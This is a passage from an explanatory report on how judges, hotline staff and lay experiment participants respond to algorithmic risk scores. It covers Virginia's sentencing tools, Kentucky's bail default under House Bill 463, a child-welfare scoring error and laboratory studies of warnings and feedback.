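The tool alone scored 0.803. About 32% of these defendants missed court or were rearrested, so a person who ignored the cases and answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. None of the six conditions did better than that. These participants were weak forecasters, and some of the gains may have come from making fewer wild guesses rather than from distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

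The explanation listed the facts that had notably raised or lowered a prediction, much like the notice that Stevenson and Slobogin proposed for judges. It did not make people more accurate or help them discount poor predictions. In a parallel task about loans, with 732 participants, explanations were the only presentation that led people to rely more on better advice, so they may work in some settings. The experiment also did not test the proposal's main purpose, because participants only predicted risk, and Stevenson and Slobogin were worried about a judge who also weighs youth as a reason for leniency.

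Feedback lowered participants' accuracy to the level of people who never saw a score. After each answer, participants learned whether the defendant had failed. Their accuracy seems to have fallen because outcomes are all or nothing. After the first case, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as if a correct forecast had to be certain. Participants matched the score in 42.9% of first predictions but in only about 26% of later ones.

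Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave participants feedback after each yes-or-no answer and found no visible effect, whether the early advice was mostly right or mostly wrong. With only 20 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a judge would learn far less than these participants did, because she hears what happened to a defendant months later, if at all.

In a further experiment by the same team, paying people for correct answers did not make them more responsive to advice, but paying them to agree with the program did. The share of answers they changed rose from 7.6% to about 14% or 15%, depending on the size of the penalty for wrongly departing from its advice. Accuracy improved only with the larger penalty, to 64.5%. Rules that discourage judges from disagreeing with a tool could similarly raise its influence, whether or not its advice is good.

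The most successful remedy in the table was making people commit to an estimate before they saw the score, which raised accuracy slightly, from 0.774 to 0.782. But the accuracy of their first estimates, made before they saw the score for that case, already averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 among people who never saw scores. Apparently they had learned from earlier scores what a reasonable estimate looks like. Seeing the score for the case added another 0.010.

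Deciding first also seemed to shrink the racial gap in the score's influence. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people did, its influence on people who saw the score straight away was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. Among people who decided first, the gap was 0.07. These gaps are not quite comparable, because Green and Chen measured influence against people's own first estimates when they decided first, and against other people's average estimate when they did not. A second measure, which avoids this problem, compares how far people's final answers departed from the score for each race. The racial gap on this measure also shrank, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

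Even so, people who decided first were no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. A court that adopted the practice would still gain a record of what the judge thought before she saw the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had no such record when it decided whether COMPAS had affected Loomis's sentence.

### Warnings

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the *Loomis* warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who later reoffended.

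Engel and Grgić-Hlača then rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the tool's accuracy was low, which addresses the complaint that the official text doesn't indicate how sceptical judges should be. The results were essentially the same. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction from the start, so the earlier result did not depend on making them decide before seeing it.

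Stronger measures did have an effect, but a harmful one. According to Max Planck Law, a network of German research institutes, participants followed the advice less when they received striking graphic warnings together with feedback and payment for correct answers. But they reduced their reliance most where the advice was closer to the truth. A general warning gives readers a reason to distrust every score but doesn't help them identify the bad ones.

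The milder warnings may also have had little influence to correct, since advice changed only about one yes-or-no answer in thirteen in the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. A warning might matter more to a judge who relies heavily on the score, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

### Too much trust or too little?

On average, these participants trusted the scores too little. In the yes-or-no experiment, they switched to the program's answer in only 23% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it, even though the accuracy figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of those cases. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, but people who overrate their own judgment would probably discount a human adviser too.

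Other evidence suggests that people do not generally dislike advice from machines. In six experiments on other subjects, reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's may still prefer their own opinion to either.

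The risk experiments provide much less evidence about automation bias. The score already used all the information in Green and Chen's profiles except race and gender. Participants saw nothing like a hospital letter explaining a missed court date, so they had almost no way to spot the tool's errors. When they departed from the score, they were mostly reweighing the same facts, which the tool did better.

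"Bad advice" also has a limited meaning in these studies. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 70% chance of missing court and he turns up. The researchers count that prediction as poor, even if seven in ten people like him do miss court. No judge could have known in advance that he would be one of the three who turn up, so it is unsurprising that people failed to rely more on better predictions. With a miscalculated score, by contrast, the correct facts exist somewhere and a careful reader might find them.

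### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants were online workers rather than judges, and their predictions affected no one. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) gives both as reasons why such findings may not apply to high-stakes decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in their local customs, which would make the comparison less clear. But random assignment addresses much of that problem, as the experiment with 340 judges shows, and it is harder to recruit enough judges.

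The case summaries are also unrealistically simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants receive the same few relevant facts about every defendant, while judges read police reports, victims' statements and unstructured clinical opinions. A score may help more when the file is disorderly, because it directs attention to predictive facts, but it may also do more harm if it leads a busy judge to skip evidence that contradicts it.

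Finally, participants lose only a few cents for a mistake, whereas a judge who releases a dangerous defendant may face press coverage. Earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that time pressure increases over-reliance on machines and that having to answer to others reduces it. Bail judges face both, so it is hard to say whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate the influence of scores on their decisions. Field studies give some reason to expect smaller effects in practice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), an experiment in university admissions, notes that professional judgment often weakens the effect of algorithmic advice in real institutions. The randomised trial in Dane County tested the effect of such advice with a real judge and real defendants.

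### When the score itself was wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave officials wrong risk scores on real cases, which no ethics board would let researchers do deliberately. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the system flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation. Staff could dismiss a flagged case only with a supervisor's approval. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated its score from incorrect data. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove a flag.

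De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. The tool clearly influenced staff. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that its formula, correctly applied, would flag. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But staff did not always follow the tool, and they followed it less often when it was wrong to flag a case. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

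Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices. After the investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

This is the best evidence here that people can resist a wrong score, but more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. Staff also may not have noticed any errors. They had the caller's account and the original records, and may have reached their own view from better information than the tool had. That may be enough of a safeguard when officials have such information and time to read it, but a judge with a COMPAS report and a few minutes may have neither.

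The hotline staff also had the advantage of having learned to assess cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people who start work with a score on the screen would do as well, or whether explaining the scores would have helped. With a list of the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have decided they no longer needed to open the records.

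## Virginia: advisory scores at felony sentencing

Virginia has attached risk scores to its felony sentencing guidelines for more than twenty years. Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, its judges were sentencing real people, and they could disregard the scores without giving a reason. The reform was meant to reduce the number of nonviolent offenders sent to jail or prison. The scores changed which offenders were sent there but did not reduce the number, and reoffending did not fall either.

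### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, made prisoners serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. They asked a new sentencing commission to build a tool to identify the people least likely to reoffend. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, a revised version went statewide in July 2002. A tool for sex offenders, introduced a year earlier, allows longer sentences for those at high risk.

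| | Nonviolent tool | Sex offender tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | People convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud, with no violent record, for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison | People convicted of rape or sexual assault |
| What it predicts | A new felony conviction within three years | An arrest within five years for a sex offence or another crime against a person |
| What the score changes | Below the cutoff, the guidelines also recommend "diversion": probation or another alternative, or a short jail term instead of prison | Above three successive cutoffs, the top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300% |
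| What the judge may still do | Impose the normal jail or prison term | Stay within the normal range |

For example, if a sex offender's normal range ends at 10 years, a high score raises the top to 15, 20 or 40 years.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction. The cover page shows the judge the normal sentence range and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the defendant scored below the cutoff. The score is on a later page. Neither tool gives a probability of reoffending.

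Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The tools widen the range of sentences that fall within the guidelines, so fewer sentences need explaining. A judge can follow a recommendation to divert a defendant, or ignore it and impose the normal prison term, without explaining the choice. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts both choices as agreement with the guidelines. It reports an agreement rate of 88.4% for nonviolent defendants with a score, although only 49.3% of those recommended for an alternative received one.

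Judges also share these decisions with prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the scores while they negotiated. Some plea agreements fixed the sentence, subject to the judge's approval. Prosecutors therefore exercised some of the discretion attributed to judges below.

### What happened at the cutoffs

The main study of both tools, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), compared defendants just above and just below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac first checked that the two groups were alike in age, criminal record and recommended sentence. They also looked for signs that officials had adjusted the points to get defendants under the cutoff, and found none.

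Nonviolent defendants just inside the diversion cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just over their first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Stevenson and Doleac's revised article (2024), published under the same title, also concluded that judges responded to the tool. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months at the nonviolent cutoff, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

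Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they diverted 16% of those it did not recommend. Judges would have been more lenient with people who had short records anyway, so the tool probably didn't cause most of this 28-point gap. The 6-point jump at the cutoff is better evidence of the recommendation's effect.

The scores also affected sentences for defendants further from the cutoff. No scores exist for people sentenced before Virginia introduced the tool, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated them from age, offence and criminal record. After the introduction, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

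### How individual sentences moved and the total did not

To measure the overall effect, the two economists compared defendants eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after July 2002. The 2023 figures cover 64,675 people. Incarceration among eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any fall within the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point, far below the legislature's target of 25%.

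An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 nonviolent defendants are eligible, and 40 of them score below the cutoff.

| | Diverted without the tool | Diverted with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people with a ticked box | 14 | 18 |
| 60 people with an empty box | 13 | 9 |
| All 100 | 27 | 27 |

With the tool, judges divert four more people in the first group and four fewer in the second. The diversion rates with the tool, 45% and 15%, are close to the real ones. The rates without it are guesses, but a similar shift must have happened if the recommendation led judges to divert some people they otherwise wouldn't have and the total number of diversions stayed the same.

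The worksheets never recommended harsher sentences for anyone, but judges apparently took an empty box as a sign of danger. It meant only that the defendant was not among the lowest-risk offenders. The comparison at the cutoff could not show this effect because it measures the gap between the two groups, not which group's sentences changed.

The sex offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet after its introduction the incarceration rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. These are the 2019 figures, which exclude sexual assault because the guidelines for that offence changed at the same time. Most defendants' sentencing ranges were not raised, and judges seem to have found this reassuring. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may also have protected judges from blame if someone given a lenient sentence reoffended.

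### Why reoffending did not fall

Even with the same number of people behind bars, the tool could have reduced crime by shifting incarceration from lower-risk people to higher-risk ones. But the online appendix estimates that new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points, which could be chance. Within three years of release, they rose by 1.6 points, which is less likely to be chance.

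The working paper found no sign of one possible explanation, that incarceration made high-risk people more likely to offend after release. Defendants just outside the diversion cutoff, who were incarcerated more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, because an 8-point fall is suspiciously large for a 6-point difference in incarceration, even with the longer sentences. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted convictions instead of charges.

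Weak prediction is a better explanation. The tool's AUC was only 0.579, where 0.5 is chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning tool that used many more facts, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591. They suggest that the figures are low partly because everyone with a score had committed a similar, fairly minor offence, which makes it harder to tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

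The tool was too weak to produce a large gain. Among defendants who avoided incarceration, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest tenth. If judges had exchanged four people in every hundred, as in the example, and each exchange had achieved that full 14-point difference, they would have prevented about half a reconviction per hundred defendants. The study's margin of error was about 1 percentage point either way, so it could have missed such a gain, though its estimate was in the opposite direction.

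### Leniency towards the young

Judges also declined to follow the tool on youth, one of its strongest predictors. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, compared with nine for five or more earlier terms in adult jail or prison. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence, whether or not the box was ticked.

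The tool still led to somewhat harsher sentencing of young defendants. After its introduction, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about 12%. Some judges may have counted youth twice, as Stevenson and Slobogin feared, though there is no way to confirm this from sentencing records. But judges kept most of their leniency toward young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' relative chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points and lengthened their relative sentences by roughly half.

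The 2023 appendix repeats the exercise with several definitions of full compliance, and the choice matters a great deal.

| | Change in incarceration of eligible defendants | Change for those under 23, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| What judges did | No clear change | +4 points |
| No incarceration for anyone with a low score | −19 points | +12 points |
| The same, except that low scorers facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |

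The published abstract describes this as a trade-off between less incarceration and longer sentences for youth. If nobody with a low score is incarcerated, young defendants' sentences become longer only relative to those of older defendants. People above the cutoff keep the sentence they actually received, so no young defendant serves longer than the judge ordered. The gap widens because older defendants are more likely to have low scores and therefore avoid incarceration. With the 12-month jail terms, some low scorers would serve longer than they actually did, because judges had given them probation or less time in jail. The 2019 simulation replaced the actual sentence of everyone above the cutoff with a standard one for their score and guideline range, which removed the leniency that young defendants had received.

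*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the published article's prediction that strict adherence would also have led to "a small increase in recidivism", presumably because more people would have been free to reoffend.

### Race

The nonviolent score did not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Previous incarceration contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status. A 2013 revision removed employment and marital status from the score, but racial gaps in sentencing showed no sign of changing afterwards.

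They also found no evidence that the tool had widened those gaps statewide, though they could not rule out an increase of about 12% in black defendants' relative sentences. Judges already sentenced black defendants more harshly before they had scores, so a tool that rated those defendants as riskier did not necessarily widen the gaps. Among the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff, however, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the tool arrived. This is concerning, but it is weaker evidence than the statewide result because those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

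The appendix also compares defendants who had the same score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | about one-eighth longer |

The first three differences are consistent with judges showing mercy to people they considered less to blame or whose families needed them. The last has no comparable justification. Since the comparison holds the score constant, that difference came from the people who used the tool or from unrecorded facts about the cases.

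### How the influence faded

The jump at the nonviolent cutoff was largest in the first two years. It had shrunk by the third, and for most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have paid attention at first because of training and novelty, or they may have tried the tool and found it uninformative.

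The 49.3% figure for 2025 is an apparent recovery, but it includes an unknown number of people whom judges would have diverted anyway. The tool has also changed since the original study, and about a third of the alternative punishments included a jail term in place of prison.

Judges now rarely use the part of the sentencing range that the sex offender tool adds. In the year to June 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission recorded 72 sexual assault defendants with a raised range. Judges used the added part for eight of them, and for none of the 61 rape defendants with a raised range. In sexual assault cases, judges exceeded the normal range more often when the tool had not raised it (23%) than when it had (17%), even though without a raised range they had to give written reasons for doing so.

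A survey of Virginia's 161 circuit judges in the winter of 2017–18, which 85 answered, helps explain the scores' limited influence. Eight in ten respondents accepted that the risk of a new crime should count in sentencing drug and property offenders. But only about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience, according to Stevenson and Doleac, who also quote one judge as saying, "I also don't go to psychics." Seven in ten called the local alternatives to incarceration, such as drug treatment, less than adequate, so a judge who agrees that an offender is low risk may still lack a suitable alternative.

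In fiscal year 2016, some judges gave alternative sentences to 7% of their low-risk defendants and others to 85%, so a defendant's chance of benefiting from a low score depended heavily on the judge.

This instability also makes it hard to predict the effect of a better tool. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses the Virginia records to design an algorithm that would remain fair even if judges followed it selectively. In its simulations, judges respond to the new tool as they did to the original, but their response to the original changed within three years.

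### Did discretion defeat the reform or protect something?

The title of Stevenson and Doleac's early policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), suggests that judges obstructed both the legislature's goal and its chosen method. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judicial resistance to risk tools, instead treats Virginia as a case in which human discretion limited a tool's harm to young people but also its benefits.

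The second reading is convincing for young offenders, with whom judges were pursuing an aim that the score does not measure. The judges' leniency fits a long legal tradition of blaming young offenders less, and it was too consistent to be carelessness. Judges were probably not predicting risk better than the score, either. The researchers checked this using their own risk estimate and found no pattern of judges diverting people who were safer than their scores implied.

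But leniency towards the young by itself lowers incarceration, so it cannot explain why incarceration failed to fall. Incarceration stayed up because judges declined to divert 56% of the people recommended for diversion and became stricter with people who had an empty box. Some of those decisions may also have reflected a view of what the crime deserved, and others a shortage of treatment places. Judges who misread the empty box were not protecting any value. The first reading is stronger on this half of the record, and the harsher treatment of black defendants with the same score is a further reason not to defend discretion as a whole.

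Virginia could require judges to give written reasons only when they refuse a recommended diversion. This would limit their discretion to refuse diversion, but they could still show leniency to a 19-year-old with a high score. In the survey, six in ten judges thought such a rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it. One complained that explaining each refusal would take 3 to 10 minutes.

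## Kentucky: a default that judges must give reasons to reject

Kentucky's courts had used some form of risk score since 1976. In 2011, House Bill 463 required judges to consider the score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for everyone the tool classed as low or moderate risk. Judges had to give reasons only when they rejected the default, a rule similar to one that most of Virginia's judges opposed for sentencing. After the law passed, judges demanded money less often, but they still rejected the default in most cases, and much of the change faded within five years.

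### What House Bill 463 changed

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled quickly between 2000 and 2010, at great cost to the state budget. The Kentucky General Assembly passed *House Bill 463* by final votes of 96 to 1 in the House and 38 to 0 in the Senate, according to the official record. The new bail rules took effect on 8 June 2011.

Most bail decisions in Kentucky happen by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, an officer from the state's pretrial services agency interviews the defendant, calculates the risk score and calls a judge. The defendant is not on the line, no prosecutor has reviewed the charges, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which costs money only if the defendant breaks its terms. The judge can also require money before release. Kentucky bans commercial bail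 bonds, so a defendant who cannot raise the money usually stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Before June 2011, the officer could mention the risk level during the call but did not have to. Afterwards the officer had to mention it, and for low- and moderate-risk defendants the call also included a recommendation to release them without money bail. The law set no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

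A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, but Albright reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The wording of the law helps explain why. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order" release without money bail for a defendant who "poses low risk of flight" and is unlikely to be dangerous. This section did not mention the score, so a judge who disagreed with the label could decide that the defendant did not meet the condition. In July 2012 legislators amended the section to require judges to consider the tool's assessment, along with other factors. The default was still law in January 2025.

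The section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes containing the general default did not require judges who rejected it to document their reasons. Elsewhere, the statutes did require this of judges who refused release in certain drug cases, or who refused to let a defendant earn $100 towards bail for each day in jail.

Preston (2011), writing for the state's public defenders in the month the law took effect, warned that courts that carried on as before would be breaking the new laws or "bending the new laws to fit their current practices". He urged lawyers to appeal bail decisions early and often.

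### The points behind the default

Kentucky Pretrial Services had built the tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, from the state's court data. The version in use when the law took effect had twelve questions.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 |
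| Active warrant for missing court, or a missed date in an earlier felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
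| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

| Total | Label the judge heard | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Low risk | Release without money bail |
| 6 to 13 | Moderate risk | Release without money bail |
| 14 to 24 | High risk | None |

Peter, the invented shoplifter, would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for his old conviction, if both concerned misdemeanours. If he had a verified address and a job, his total would be 11. Kentucky would class him as moderate risk and recommend his release, although the invented table rated him "high risk". A history of drug abuse would raise his total to 13, and Kentucky would still recommend his release. If he then lost his job and had no other means of support, his total would reach 14 and Kentucky would no longer recommend his release.

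The state chose an ambitious cutoff of 14. About 90% of cases scored below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### How often judges followed the default

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of the reform's effects. In a policy brief from the same year, Stevenson and Doleac report that the median judge followed the default of release without money bail for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

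The effect on who actually left jail was smaller still. According to the brief, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the default every time, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points, to 100%. (It is a coincidence that the number 37 appears twice.)

Bail decisions changed more than releases did. The Intercept (2020), describing Stevenson's study, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. If that rise and the 4-point rise in releases cover the same defendants, about nine of every 13 people who newly avoided money bail would have paid and been released anyway. A count of lenient bail decisions therefore overstates how many people the law kept out of jail, though the reform still spared those nine the expense and perhaps some days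 in jail while relatives found the money.

Within a couple of years of the reform, the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the early rise in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, so some of the later decline may reflect the new tool's labels rather than judges' habits. But Virginia's judges also lost interest in their score after about two years, and their tool did not change at that point.

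### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the combined effect of everything that changed in June 2011. Albright set out to measure the effect of the recommendation alone, which she could do because the score and its labels were already in use when the recommendation was introduced. Her data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between 18 March 2011, when the state last changed the points, and 30 June 2013, just before the state dropped the tool. She left out offences for which House Bill 463 told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that rule would have changed the mix of people in jail. The court records contained only the labels, so she calculated each defendant's total score from the recorded facts.

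She first compared cases before and after the change, using high-risk cases, which the recommendation did not affect, as the comparison group. Relative to that group, release without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points, or about 50%, among low- and moderate-risk cases. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, and high-risk cases showed no similar increase.

Albright then compared decisions just below and just above each cutoff. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail below the cutoff.

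| Cutoff | What changes at the cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | The label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points, which could be chance |

At the upper cutoff, the gap was 6.5 points before the law, probably in part because judges heard "moderate" for people just below the cutoff and "high" for people just above it. Those just above were also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60% against 40%), which probably contributed to the gap. Both differences remained after the law, so the 6.2 points left after subtracting the old gap from the new one should be the effect of the recommendation.

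Before June 2011, officers could leave the labels out of the call, so part of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the word "moderate" or "high" for the first time. Albright used the lower cutoff to estimate how large this part could be. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cutoff, so the gap there depends on the labels. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, from which she concluded that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

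The new use of labels in the other 20% has to come out of the estimate:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (0.20 × effect of the label at the upper cutoff)

The label's effect is unknown, but it cannot exceed about 8.1 percentage points. Before the law, the label accounted for at most the whole 6.5-point gap, and only 80% of judges' decisions reflected it, so the maximum is 6.5 ÷ 0.80. The recommendation's effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Just above the cutoff, judges granted release without money bail in 16% of cases, so the effect is a rise of roughly 30 to 40% from that base. Defendants who scored 13 points had a slightly higher rate before the law, 18%, and from that base the rise would be about 26 to 34%.

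The range is less certain than it looks because it depends on the 80% being exact. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and her estimates for that period are noisy. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the lower end of the range would be about zero by the same calculation.

Albright also ran a check that does not depend on the 80%, using the 7% of cases in which people faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points. A judge who already knows that someone has no record, no pending case and a minor charge learns nothing more from the words "low risk". Yet when Kentucky introduced the recommendation, release without money bail rose in these cases too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. This evidence is persuasive, but House Bill 463 also capped bail for specified crimes at the amount of the fine and court costs, and judges may have seen less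 point in demanding such small sums. The cap could have affected these minor cases more than the high-risk cases that Albright compared them with.

Neither method can separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the duty to give a reason for rejecting it, because the recommendation and the duty began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. The duty may have added little, since a reason could be two words long. Or it may have mattered more, because a judge had to tell another person that she was departing from the default.

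### How a large effect leaves most defaults rejected

Lenient decisions could rise by 50% while judges still rejected the default two-thirds of the time because few decisions were lenient to begin with. The table applies Albright's figures to 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants.

| | Released without money bail | Money bail or detention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 31 | 69 |
| With the law | 46 | 54 |
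| If every judge had followed the default | 100 | 0 |

Fifteen more people in every 100 avoid money bail, an increase of about half, but that is less than a quarter of the 69 whom the default was meant to reach. Judges still reject the default for 54 in every 100. Stevenson and Doleac's figure of two-thirds is higher, but it describes the median judge rather than the average case, and a median gives no extra weight to the judges who followed the default most often.

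The contrast is sharper near the upper cutoff. After the law, judges granted release without money bail to about 29 in 100 people just below it. Going by the rate just above the cutoff, they would have released about 16 of those 29 anyway. The moderate label and the shorter felony records together account for six or seven more, and the recommendation accounts for about six. The other 71 of the 100 got money bail or stayed in jail, against the tool's advice.

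Relative figures can also change which group appears more affected. For people with a score of 0, the bottom of the scale, the reform raised the rate by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60%, a relative rise of a quarter. For people with a score of 13, near the top, it raised the rate by 10.1 points from 18%, a relative rise of more than half. The law therefore changed bail for more people in every hundred at the bottom of the scale.

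### Does a recommendation inform judges or protect them?

Albright explains the effect with a model of what a mistake costs a judge. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, the mistake is public. If the judge demands money and the person stays in jail, nobody can tell whether he would have behaved well, though the judge may still see some cost in locking him up. In the model, a judge demands money bail when

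risk of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose detaining someone causes the judge 1 unit of trouble, an offense by someone released without money bail causes 5, and half of the people who get money bail can't pay it. Demanding money bail then causes an expected 0.5 units of trouble, so the judge will demand it from anyone whose risk is above 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the recommendation if the person offends, which reduces the trouble from an offense to 2.5 units and raises the threshold for money bail to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is released without money bail only under the recommendation, although the judge's estimate of his risk is the same either way.

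The rival explanation is that a recommendation influences judges only by giving them information about the defendant's risk. If so, the recommendation should have changed little in Kentucky, where most judges already knew the labels. The blame model predicts more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, and Albright found both. The rise among people with no points is further evidence against the information explanation.

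But ruling out that explanation does not show that blame is the reason. Some judges may have changed their practice because they think judges should obey statutes. Others may have taken the default as a sign of what risk the legislature considered acceptable, or found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason over the telephone for rejecting it. All of these would produce the same pattern in the data. One version of Albright's abstract refers to "reputational cover" for judges. Another refers to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which is broader and fits the evidence better.

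The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York City judges often said in court, after bail reform, that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case supports the idea that departing from a tool increases blame. It also counts against the model's simplifying assumption that officials escape blame as long as they demanded some money.

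Kentucky elects its judges, which makes the blame explanation plausible there. Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime but may not notice unnecessary detention. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, so the comparison cannot show that appointing judges made the difference. A better test would be whether Kentucky's recommendation had a larger effect on judges about to face an election.

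If blame is the mechanism, it also helps explain why judges rejected most recommendations. A judge can share the blame with the legislature but can't shift all of it, because her name is on the order and everyone knows she could have rejected the recommendation.

### Black and white defendants at moderate risk

The default was the same for everyone with the same label, but in an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override it for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. The 15-point rise is an average, so one group may have benefited more than the other.

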